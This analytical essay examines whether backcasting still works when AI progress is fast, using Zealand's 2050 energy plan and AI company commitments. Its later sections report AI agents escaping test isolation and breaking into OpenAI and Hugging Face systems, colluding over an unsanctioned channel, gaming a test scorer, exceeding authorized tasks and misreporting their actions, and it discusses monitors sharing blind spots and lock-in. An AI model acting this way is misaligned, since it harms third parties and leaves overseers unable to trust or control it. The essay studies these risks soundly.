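In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads METR's November report as bad news and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong. In May 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI system working as a researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the community forecast on the site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update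 Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

The forecasts differ partly because they define the event differently. Clark had in mind a system that can do AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Transformative AI is different from both and could arrive years after either.

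The evidence also changes quickly. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell. About half a year later, METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. A planner who had fixed a date in spring would already have a reason to move it.

The date also depends partly on what people decide. Amodei called for companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Smith estimates that halving the pace of progress would delay an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Delays of that size matter to a company, but they are small compared with how much forecasters disagree.

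No single timetable can suit both forecasts. Averaging 2028 and 2050 gives 2039, which is eleven years too late for one forecast and eleven years too early for the other. In the Zealand example, Clark's AI researcher would probably arrive before the last oil boiler is sold in 2030, while the experts' median falls in 2050, the year the plan ends.

### One pathway, several speeds

The argument that AI could compress decades of change into years is therefore strong for some parts of a pathway and weak for others. The table extends recent rates over five years and is not a forecast. Its figure for firms assumes that adoption continues in a straight line, which it rarely does.

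| Part of the pathway | Recent pace | Change in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon of AI models | Doubles every 4 to 7 months | 380-fold to 33,000-fold |
| AI computing capacity | Doubles about every 7 months | About 380-fold |
| US firms using AI | 6 percentage points a year | From 22% to 52% |
| Major AI legislation | More than 3 years per law | One law, perhaps |
| Factories, power plants and much infrastructure | 51-year average turnover | About 10% replaced |

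A conventional backcast puts all of these on a single timeline. That was reasonable when the equipment, the slowest part, set the pace for the rest. In a heating plan today, the dates for laying pipes may still hold, but the dates for designing the network or writing its control software could be wrong by years.

The fast-changing parts also affect the slow ones, as with the renewed interest in gas-fired power stations that RMI reported. If a utility builds one for a data centre in 2027 and it lasts for the average turnover time of its group, it will run until 2078, when the AI models it was built to power will be about 50 years out of date.

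## The planner who must last until the goal

Zealand's energy plan runs until 2050, but the region will merge with the neighbouring Capital Region in January 2027 under a health reform that Danish parties agreed in 2024. The plan may survive, because the new region could adopt it or the municipalities and utilities could carry on without a region, but whoever takes over will need more than the written plan.

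When backcasters assume that the planner lasts, they assume that four things last:

- The *institution* is the organisation or coalition that takes decisions about the plan.
- Its *mandate* is its authority to pursue the goal, for example under a law or a company policy.
- Its *values* are its reasons for wanting the end state, including what it would refuse to sacrifice to get there.
- Its *power to act* is the money, staff and legal force that the steps on the pathway require.

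Planner persistence means that, even if the people change, all four hold until the end state arrives or pass to a successor that continues the plan.

Any of the four can fail while the others remain. Zealand has never had much power to act. Suppose it gained formal authority over energy planning, and a new majority on the regional council then repealed the 2050 target. The region would keep its staff and budget but lose the mandate. A change of values is harder to notice. Suppose instead the council keeps the target, mainly because it attracts subsidies, and lifts the ban on imported biomass because imports are cheaper. The region still appears to be on track for 2050, but for a future that the original plan ruled out.

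### Who is supposed to act

Many backcasts don't identify a planner. Josefin Wangel's 2011 review of the field, *Exploring social structures and agency in backcasting studies for sustainable development*, found that the studies rarely specify who is to change things. If a backcast doesn't specify who is responsible for a step, nobody can check whether that person or organization will still be around when the step is due.

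In *Walking together by asking questions*, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026) compared backcasting with prefiguration, the practice of living out a desired society in the present, as people in eco-villages do. They see backcasters paying more attention to agency, but still count the role and position of the people who make the change among the field's open questions. They also suggest that participants could begin some changes themselves. Otherwise a workshop produces only an agenda, and change depends on outsiders adopting it.

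Analysts can partly address this by studying the institutions a pathway depends on. *The missing link* (2011) added an analysis of institutions, covering international agreements and the policy of each sector, to a backcast of a low-carbon national energy system. It concluded that the addition made backcasts considerably more useful. The paper was assessing its own method, but the conclusion is plausible because a pathway that depends on an international agreement needs a different planner from one that depends on a town council.

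Shove and Walker (2007) made a harsher criticism in *CAUTION! Transitions ahead*. They were writing about transition management, a Dutch approach in which governments and their partners try to steer whole systems, such as energy or transport, towards sustainability. The criticism applies to backcasting too, because transition managers often use a backcast as one step.

Shove and Walker argue that managers are part of the system they try to steer, not outsiders who control it. Managers see only some of the system, and their idea of a good future comes partly from present arrangements. When a plan seems to work, the reason may be people's improvised repairs along the way as much as anyone's foresight.

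They also ask on whose authority the managers act. Most people will agree to a "sustainable" energy system, but the agreement breaks down once someone proposes including nuclear power, as happened in Britain. Workshops don't necessarily settle such conflicts, and participants can come away feeling that the organisers have absorbed their dissent without answering it. Managers whose mandate depends on a vague word like "sustainable" may therefore lose it once the plan becomes specific.

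People other than the planner are also changing the system, with different goals. Shove and Walker's example is that while transition managers concentrated on the changes they wanted, air conditioning spread through countries that had done without it. Shove and Walker also ask how managers can recognise the early signs of a change that takes decades, and what they should do if it speeds up.

This criticism applies even more to an AI company than to an energy ministry. The company may set out to make AI safe, but it also competes to build the most capable models, and it needs investors and customers to pay for both.

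### Four commitments about AI

AI companies and governments began making large public commitments about advanced AI in 2023. Several of the best-known commitments have already ended or changed.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. It gave the team four years to work out how to get AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. If he is right, the team had begun to lose its power to act before it lost its mandate. Leike moved to Anthropic to continue the same work, so at least some of the team's values persisted after it was dissolved.

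Anthropic's own pledge lasted longer. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. A rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic was free to change the mandate because it had written it, and it did so although neither the institution nor its power to act had weakened.

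President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The presidency and the federal departments kept the powers the order had relied on. The Commerce Department also kept its AI Safety Institute, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

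The European Union changed only the dates of the AI Act's special duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules. A sixteen-month delay would barely matter in a 42-year energy plan, but task horizons that double every four to seven months grow 5-fold to 16-fold in that time, so the duties will first apply to much more capable systems.

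| Commitment | Time until it ended or changed | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | 10 months | The team and its mandate | The company |
| US executive order on AI | 15 months | The mandate | The presidency and its legal powers |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | 2 years | The start dates | The law and its enforcers |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | 2 years 5 months | The mandate | The company and its resources |

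These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because broken commitments attract more attention than kept ones, such as the EU's ban on practices like social scoring, which took effect on schedule in February 2025. But the parent institution survived in all four cases, so a planner who asks only whether an organisation will still exist in ten years is likely to miss the more common ways plans fail.

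### How long a commitment lasts

The yearly hazard is the rate at which commitments still in force come to an end. If the hazard stays constant at *h*, a commitment lasts *T* years with probability e^(−*hT*). With a hazard of 0.1, the average commitment lasts ten years. It survives 30 years with a probability of only 5%, and five years with a probability of 61%. (The 0.1 is an illustration and not an estimate.)

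A plan needs all four parts of planner persistence, so their hazards add up. If the institution, mandate, values and power to act fail independently, each with a hazard of 0.025 per year, each would last 40 years on average, but all four together would last an average of only ten.

If AI compresses 30 years of change into five, the planner is more likely to last until the goal only if upheaval speeds up by less than the pace of change does. If upheaval also speeds up sixfold, the hazard rises to 0.6 a year, and the planner's chance of lasting five years is 5%, the same as its chance of lasting 30 years at the original hazard. The chance depends only on the hazard multiplied by the number of years, which is 3 in both cases.

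Transformative AI may bring more upheaval. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that wars and major shifts of power largely result from technological progress and social processes. AI could speed up both, and if upheaval sped up with them, people would live through a lot of turmoil in a single year.

Some upheaval happens at the same rate however fast AI improves, though. American presidents serve four-year terms, and an election ended the executive order. Anthropic's pledge, by contrast, seems to have given way to competition, which is more likely to intensify as AI progress speeds up. If half of the original hazard stays the same and half rises sixfold, the total is 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and a commitment has a 17% chance of lasting five years. That is better than the planner's chance under the 30-year plan, but much worse than the 61%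 chance of lasting five years at the original hazard.

If some commitments are more durable than others, the formula underestimates how many will last through a long plan. Suppose half of them have a hazard of 0.02 and half a hazard of 0.18. The average is still 0.1, but 28% survive for 30 years, nearly all of them from the more durable half. A planner may therefore gain more from choosing a durable form of commitment than from shortening the plan. For example, a statute is harder to undo than an executive order because repealing it takes a vote in both houses of Congress, while a president can revoke an order alone.

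### Was any planner ever stable?

Someone who has worked in energy policy might find all this naive, because no planner has ever been stable. Meadowcroft (2009), in *What about the politics?*, expected the long-term transformation of energy systems to be "messy, conflictual, and highly disjointed". Nine presidents held office between 1976 and 2025, and none adopted Lovins's path as a plan for the whole period. American energy demand still seems to have roughly followed that path, at least until 2012.

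Shove and Walker take a similar position. They doubt that anyone can steer a whole system, and admit that readers could take their article as an invitation to give up. But they agree with the Dutch researcher Arie Rip that planners need an "illusion of agency". People who believe they can make a difference will act and repair what breaks, so something gets done, even if it isn't what they intended. AI can hardly remove the stable planner if that planner was always a useful fiction.

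The objection is right that a plan can succeed without one continuous planner, but energy systems tolerate interruptions unusually well. A wind turbine subsidised by one government keeps running under the next, while a duty to report safety tests ends the day a president revokes it. Slow systems also leave time to recover. If supporters need three years to revive a lapsed commitment, they lose a tenth of a 30-year plan but more than half of a five-year one.

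It therefore matters whether somebody with a mandate and the power to act is present when a decision comes up. In Zealand, an oil boiler that the plan misses in 2028 comes up for replacement again in 2048. But once a company lets anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot take them back, whoever runs the company afterwards.

### Institutions that last too long

Finnveden and colleagues are best known for the opposite concern, that AI could make institutions so durable that nobody would ever correct their early mistakes. This is lock-in, where values, institutions or holders of power can no longer be changed. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that lock-in would then be feasible, but say little about how likely it is. Their argument has three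 premises.

*An institution with AGI could preserve its goals exactly.* Written texts record too little to do this. Nobody can establish what the Bible's writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. An institution with AGI could store whole minds that understand its goals, and ask them about new cases. It could also keep many copies and correct each against the others. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, a majority vote gets that place wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and with five copies this falls to about 0.001%. These figures hold only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep its copies far apart.

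*AI systems could pursue those goals faithfully.* They could do all the institution's work, replacing human officials who have ambitions of their own. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably share their makers' goals. They think the problem would be easier for a dominant institution, which would need only human-level systems. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could keep rivals from using anything better.

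A faithful system might still change its goals as it learned about the world. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, and have copies with less exposure to new ideas supervise the others. It could also have many copies vote on important questions. As a last resort, it could forbid any inquiry that might change a system's goals, and halt progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this premise than of the other two, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

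The premise that nobody could overthrow the institution assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic power. Its loyal AI systems could outnumber everyone else and watch for threats, and it could rebuild from its scattered copies after almost any disaster. The main exception is an encounter with aliens.

Past regimes fell for reasons that such an institution could remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, the succession of leaders was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. The institutions there survived while their values changed. AI systems need not age or die, so they would need no successors. It is uncertain how much this matters, because Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis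 in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing.

They conclude that an institution could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. An even chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly hazard of about 0.0000007, roughly 140,000 times lower than 0.1. No historical record could confirm such a figure, so the claim rests on the three premises alone. Even a much shorter lock-in would be a problem for a backcast. Suppose that AI systems enforce Zealand's ban on imported biomass, and that by 2080 farmers can grow the crops without displacing any forest. A council that reviewed the ban every five years would lift it, but a locked-in institution might still be enforcing it in 2200.

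A dominant group could achieve lock-in gradually, first securing a few decades of stability and then extending it as the technology improved. Finnveden and colleagues add that human leaders in a fast-changing world might have to make society much more stable just to stay alive and in power. The sixfold rise in hazard would therefore give them a motive for lock-in. They would be choosing what to make permanent amid rapid change, with little time to discover their mistakes.

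### Doubts about lock-in

Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case, described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. A post on Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, had also criticised him on this point. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail about whether lock-in is feasible, though this doesn't make lock-in more likely. Riedel, whose informal notes Karnofsky had linked to, is one of the paper's three authors.

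The most doubtful part is how an institution would become dominant. Finnveden and colleagues consider a case in which a large majority of the world's military and economic powers agree to set one up. The EU has just postponed its rules on job-screening software, so a permanent world institution seems unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AI might make agreement easier, because rival states could jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise and would no longer have to trust each other to keep it. But they would still have to trust the systems, so this answer depends on the least certain of the three premises.

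If no institution becomes dominant, competition may decide which values survive. Hanson has described such a future, in which groups that spread through space differ from one another and the successful ones multiply.

Careful moral reflection may lead everyone to similar values. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could lock in different values. Finnveden and colleagues concede this and merely hope such institutions would be rare.

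They think that if nobody learns to make AI systems loyal, the likelier result is a world run by AI systems with goals of their own, which would be a worse loss of human influence. This is their reply to anyone who might expect the argument to fail in that case. They don't treat all stability as bad, since people might want to protect basic rights permanently, for instance. They think an institution could keep its values open by resisting every change except those that come from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

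A small group that takes power with the help of loyal AI systems seems a more realistic danger than a treaty among all the great powers. The group would not need its rivals' agreement if it could defeat them, and it could begin with a few decades of stability.

### Failed, or learned?

Planner persistence includes keeping the same values, but planners sometimes ought to change theirs. Participatory backcasters even hope for what Saglietti and colleagues call higher-order learning, in which participants come to see the problem differently after dealing with other people or understanding the issue better. A council that set out to replace oil boilers might learn that its residents mostly want warm houses and low bills, and put insulation first. On a strict reading, the council fails the test of planner persistence because its values changed, though a backcaster would probably count the exercise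 as a success.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest ways to detect unwanted value changes in AI systems, and two of these methods also work for organisations. One is to ask whether the earlier planner would accept the change after hearing a short, honest account of the reasons for it. The other is to ask whether the later planner would have reached the same view if it had heard the arguments in a different order or if some irrelevant circumstance had changed.

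Anthropic might pass the first test, since in 2023 it could well have accepted that a pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. The second test is harder, because the company would have to show that it would have dropped the pledge even if pausing had cost it no revenue, and outsiders can't check that. Dario Amodei's later call for the whole industry to slow down is consistent both with a company that still values caution but no longer believes in acting alone and with one that prefers rules that also bind its competitors.

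The executive order doesn't fit these tests, because one planner replaced another. Biden's officials would not have accepted Trump's reasons, but elections exist so that voters can replace planners whose goals they reject. A plan that no election could change would itself be a small case of lock-in, which limits how much persistence a democratic planner should want.

It also matters who decides that a change counts as learning. Walker and Shove (2007), in a companion article on governing with changing goals, warn that methods designed to bring disagreement into the open also obscure some of it. An organiser may report that a workshop "learned" to accept imported biomass when opponents of the imports had merely stopped coming. If the council lifts the ban because new evidence shows that the forests are safe, the original planners could accept its reasons, but if it can point only to the price,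 it has given up part of the goal.

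## AI agents as actors along the route

A planner who keeps the same goal for thirty years can still fail if something else the plan relies on changes its behaviour. The wind turbines and biogas plants in the Zealand study turn wind into electricity and manure into gas whatever the region has announced about 2050, so Damsø and colleagues could treat them purely as means. Backcasting's third assumption is that no technology changes its behaviour in response to the plan, but an AI agent might.

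### Instrument, delegate, actor

AI can have three roles on a pathway:

- An *instrument* produces a result when a person asks for it, and the person decides what to do next. The program that estimates tomorrow's heat demand is an instrument.
- A *delegate* carries out a whole step towards a goal that somebody has set, and makes the smaller choices itself. The agent that buys a utility's power all winter is a delegate.
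- An *actor* responds to the plan. It changes what it does because of what the planner has announced, or because of what it expects the planner to do later.

Whether an AI system is an actor depends on its situation as much as on the system itself. If the utility's agent learns that the council will subsidise heat storage next year and puts off buying a tank until then, it has become an actor, even though it is still keeping heating costs down as the utility told it to. To become an actor, an AI system only has to be able to read the plan and pursue a goal, which can be somebody else's.

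If AI is an instrument, the planner needs to know how much faster or cheaper it makes a step. If AI is a delegate, the planner also needs to know how often the step turns out as intended. If AI is an actor, the planner may have to choose a different step, because the AI's response can undo the original one.

### A decision or a game

A planner who controls every step faces a decision problem. Call the state of the region at time *t* *x*ₜ and the planner's action *a*ₜ. The next state depends on these two alone:

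*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

To work backwards, the planner finds the states from which one action reaches the goal, then repeats the search from those states until it arrives at the present. This can take a lot of work, but the planner only needs to know *f*, which covers things like how long boilers last and how much heat a pipe loses.

An actor adds a choice of its own, *b*ₜ:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *b*ₜ)

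The planner is now in a game. Game theorists solve simple games by backward induction, which resembles backcasting. They start with the last move, work out what the player who makes it would choose, and take that choice as given when they analyse the move before. To do this they have to know what each player wants. (An agent "wants" whatever its behaviour tends to bring about, which implies nothing about feelings.)

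Take the ban on new oil boilers in 2030. If boilers last twenty years and their ages are evenly spread, half will be gone by 2040 and all by 2050. Now suppose that every household has an agent that buys its equipment, and that oil is the cheapest way to heat a house over a boiler's lifetime. When the council announces the ban, the agents replace every boiler more than ten years old just before it takes effect. In 2040 all the boilers are still running, because none has yet passed its twentieth year. The region still reaches its end state in 2050, but it loses all the savings it expected in the 2030s. (The agents would need about ten times the usual number of installers in the final year, so the real effect would be smaller.)

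If the households had told their agents to keep this year's spending low, the agents would not buy boilers early, and the council's timetable would hold. The ban's effect therefore depends on instructions the council has never seen. The council could tax heating oil so that buying early no longer saves money, or announce the ban on the day it takes effect, but to choose, it would again have to guess what the agents are trying to do.

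### How much work AI companies already delegate

AI companies have probably delegated more to AI than anyone else, and Anthropic publishes the most figures about it. Its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. By Anthropic's count, the share had been under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led.

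Claude's share of Anthropic's code has grown even more, from the low single digits before February 2025 to above 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic. The company said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that the share had passed 90% by September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" to the code or state how much goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. Because Anthropic sells a coding agent, the figure also serves as advertising.

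The amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and then that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much in the third. Some of that jump may come from the switch from the typical engineer to the average, since a few very heavy users can pull up an average. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

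The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely by itself. The Indian Express adds that human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. On this evidence, AI at Anthropic is mostly an instrument and a delegate.

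The company's people now spend much of their time supervising. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August 2026, the agents employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to instruct them or approve something. If the six hours include this waiting, the agents were active for a little over an hour per human hour. Either way, human attention now limits how much the company can delegate.

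### Ten delegated steps

Suppose a planner delegates ten steps of a pathway to an AI agent that does each one as intended 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the probability that all ten steps succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so even this high reliability on each step leaves about a 40% chance that at least one fails.

If a checker catches 90% of the failures in time to fix them, the chance that a step fails and stays wrong falls from 5% to 0.5%, and all ten steps succeed 95% of the time. To do as well without a checker, the agent would have to get each step right 99.5% of the time.

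This works only if the checker catches what the agent missed. Suppose the agent misreads the ban on imported biomass as applying only to wood, and orders imported straw pellets. A second copy of the same model may well approve the order. If the two have exactly the same blind spots, the second copy catches nothing and the success rate stays at 60%. If the checker shares the blind spots behind half of the agent's failures and catches 90% of the other failures, it catches 45% of all failures.

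| Who checks each step | Failures caught | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| A model with the same blind spots | 0% | 60% | 0.6% |
| A checker with half the same blind spots | 45% | 76% | 6% |
| An independent checker | 90% | 95% | 61% |

With an independent checker, the planner can delegate about ten times as many steps at the same overall risk. But independent checking takes a lot of labor when people do it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. A company with that bottleneck has a strong reason to let a model do the reviewing as well. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes Claude as increasingly reviewing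 code and automating evaluations and safety audits. How much this helps depends on how far the reviewing model's blind spots differ from those of the model that wrote the code, which can't be inferred from the number of reviews.

The calculation also treats the agent purely as a delegate that fails by accident and doesn't respond to the checker. If an agent adapts to what the checker looks for, the 90% can fall over time even if nobody changes the check.

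### Agents outside their assigned scope

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills internally when the models bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

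METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI. The agents should have been working separately, but Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and some of them spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system.

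The agents' goal was unclear at first. In July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, without any malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own report said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. The difference matters for planning because hiding the answers would stop an agent that is looking for them but might do little to stop one that is studying the scorer. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

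The behaviour that led to the break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI had time to notice it, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on them. OpenAI had built the models and ran the computers they worked on, whereas a regional council that buys an agent from a supplier would have far less information for spotting such problems.

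The incident is weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, the tests rewarded skill at breaking into systems, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only.

GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to ordinary use, because OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. OpenAI shelved the release after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. A checker who relies on the agent's own account would miss these failures.

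The model had improved in another respect. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. Anyone who delegates has this problem. A utility, for example, wants an agent to keep looking when the first supplier has no power to sell, but to stop when nobody has approved the only option left.

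OpenAI found the fault before release and gave up a launch because of it, so the check worked in this case. The press accounts describe the behaviour as happening "occasionally" or "in some tests", so a planner has no number to use in place of the 95%. Anthropic has the problem too. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the first risk factor in the company's prospectus is that its models have taken harmful actions "that no user or third party directed".

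### When institutions stop needing people

AI could also cause planners to lose control of a plan even if every agent did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without people.

People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also have influence because the systems need them. Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more, although it is harder to see because nobody has ever lived without it. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to educate people and keep them loyal, and its officials and police can refuse an order. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies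 mostly make things for people who earn money by working.

If AI did most of the work, states would depend less on their citizens, even if no laws changed. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They depend less on their citizens, who tend to have less say. The same could happen in a state that relied on taxes from AI companies. It might still hold elections, but it would lose less by ignoring the voters.

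Kulveit and colleagues give two main reasons why people might fail to stop this. One is competition, since a company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to a rival that doesn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds this reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus, where the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to help build the next AI systems. The other is that a remedy in one area can weaken people's position in another. For example, if the state pays an income to people who have lost their wages, they become more dependent on it at a time when it has less need of them.

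Training may suffer too, because employers who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to teach people to do it, which makes the takeover more likely. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that the junior share of the company's new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. This is a small and unusual example, since Anthropic tripled in size in a year and still hired more technical staff in absolute terms. But people usually learn to review code by writing it, and Anthropic already has too few reviewers.

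Gradual disempowerment is hard to backcast as a future to avoid because it has no obvious last step. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, without a single defining event. A council that lets an AI agent choose its fuel supplier, then draft its tariffs, then answer residents' complaints may have a good reason for each decision. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring this gradual change, for example through AI's share of GDP and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

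*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI companies need investors, electricity and building permits, and people who are losing influence still have some left to use. If enough people lost their wages, the companies would also lose customers.

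An interruption in progress would not necessarily reverse the process, though, because companies and governments could go on replacing people with the models they already have. The criticism therefore weakens the paper's conclusion that humanity could lose its influence permanently more than it weakens the claim that institutions listen less to people they don't need.

Pensioners are an awkward case even for that claim, because they do little paid work but politicians court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that most workers expect to retire. No democracy has ever depended on hardly anyone's work, so nobody can test how well votes would protect people in one that did. The mechanism is plausible, but we can only speculate about how far it would go.

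### Firms and voters were always actors

An energy planner could object that none of this is new. The builders, heating engineers and unions that Lovins described in 1976 all responded to plans in their own interest, and homeowners can rush to buy boilers before a ban without AI. On this view, backcasters have always planned among actors who respond strategically, and AI agents are simply more of them.

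The objection is correct about the past, when energy planners could often treat a game with other players as a decision made alone without much error, because those players moved slowly and had familiar interests. AI agents can act faster and are easier to copy, and the planner may rely more on similar systems to monitor them.

Agents can respond to the ban faster than the many homeowners who will hear about it too late or never get round to calling an installer. An agent that reconsiders its purchases every hour has 8,760 chances to adapt between one annual review and the next. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the July incident developed a general way to cheat on their test within four hours. Mint reports that when an agent in training at OpenAI got round a block on internet access on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped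 the run about two and a half hours later. That is quick for a company, and a council that meets once a month could not match it. Physical work slows agents down as much as anyone, so speed matters most where the steps consist of buying, bidding or filing forms.

Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes together. Suppose each of Zealand's seventeen municipalities has to apply the biomass ban, and the chance of misreading it is 5%. On average 0.85 of them will get it wrong, whether seventeen different officials read it or seventeen copies of one model. The chance that all seventeen get it wrong is practically zero with the officials, but 5% with identical copies. Copying can also help a planner, who can test one copy before the municipalities use it and then correct all seventeen on the same day, which isn't possible with seventeen officials.

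*Monitoring* is the most serious difference, because it weakens the remedy for the other two. A regulator's accountants used to be independent of the utility they audited because they were different people with different training. If the utility and the regulator both use the same model, they may share its blind spots, and so may the planner if the plan also draws on that model's advice. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government may become too complex for people to review without more AI.

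A planner can avoid much of the strategic interaction with AI agents by using AI only as a tool, as the published Tool AI pathway proposes, but this means giving up the work that agents could do on the planner's behalf. A planner who does delegate can buy the checking system from a different developer, have people examine a random sample of the agent's steps, or measure the result directly. Energy planners can measure some results directly. For example, a heat meter in a Zealand basement shows whether hot water arrived, regardless of what the utility's agent reported. There is no comparable way to measure whether an AI system will stay within its instructions next year.

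## Plans made with the help of AI

A planner can also ask an AI model to help draft the pathway itself. This casts doubt on backcasting's fourth assumption, that the technology in question does not shape the planner's view of what is desirable or feasible. Some organisations already take such advice. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting startup, gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. In a survey reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*, 93% of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in foresight work, compared with 53% of public-sector respondents. Many governments, the usual readers of backcasts, may therefore be badly placed to judge such advice.

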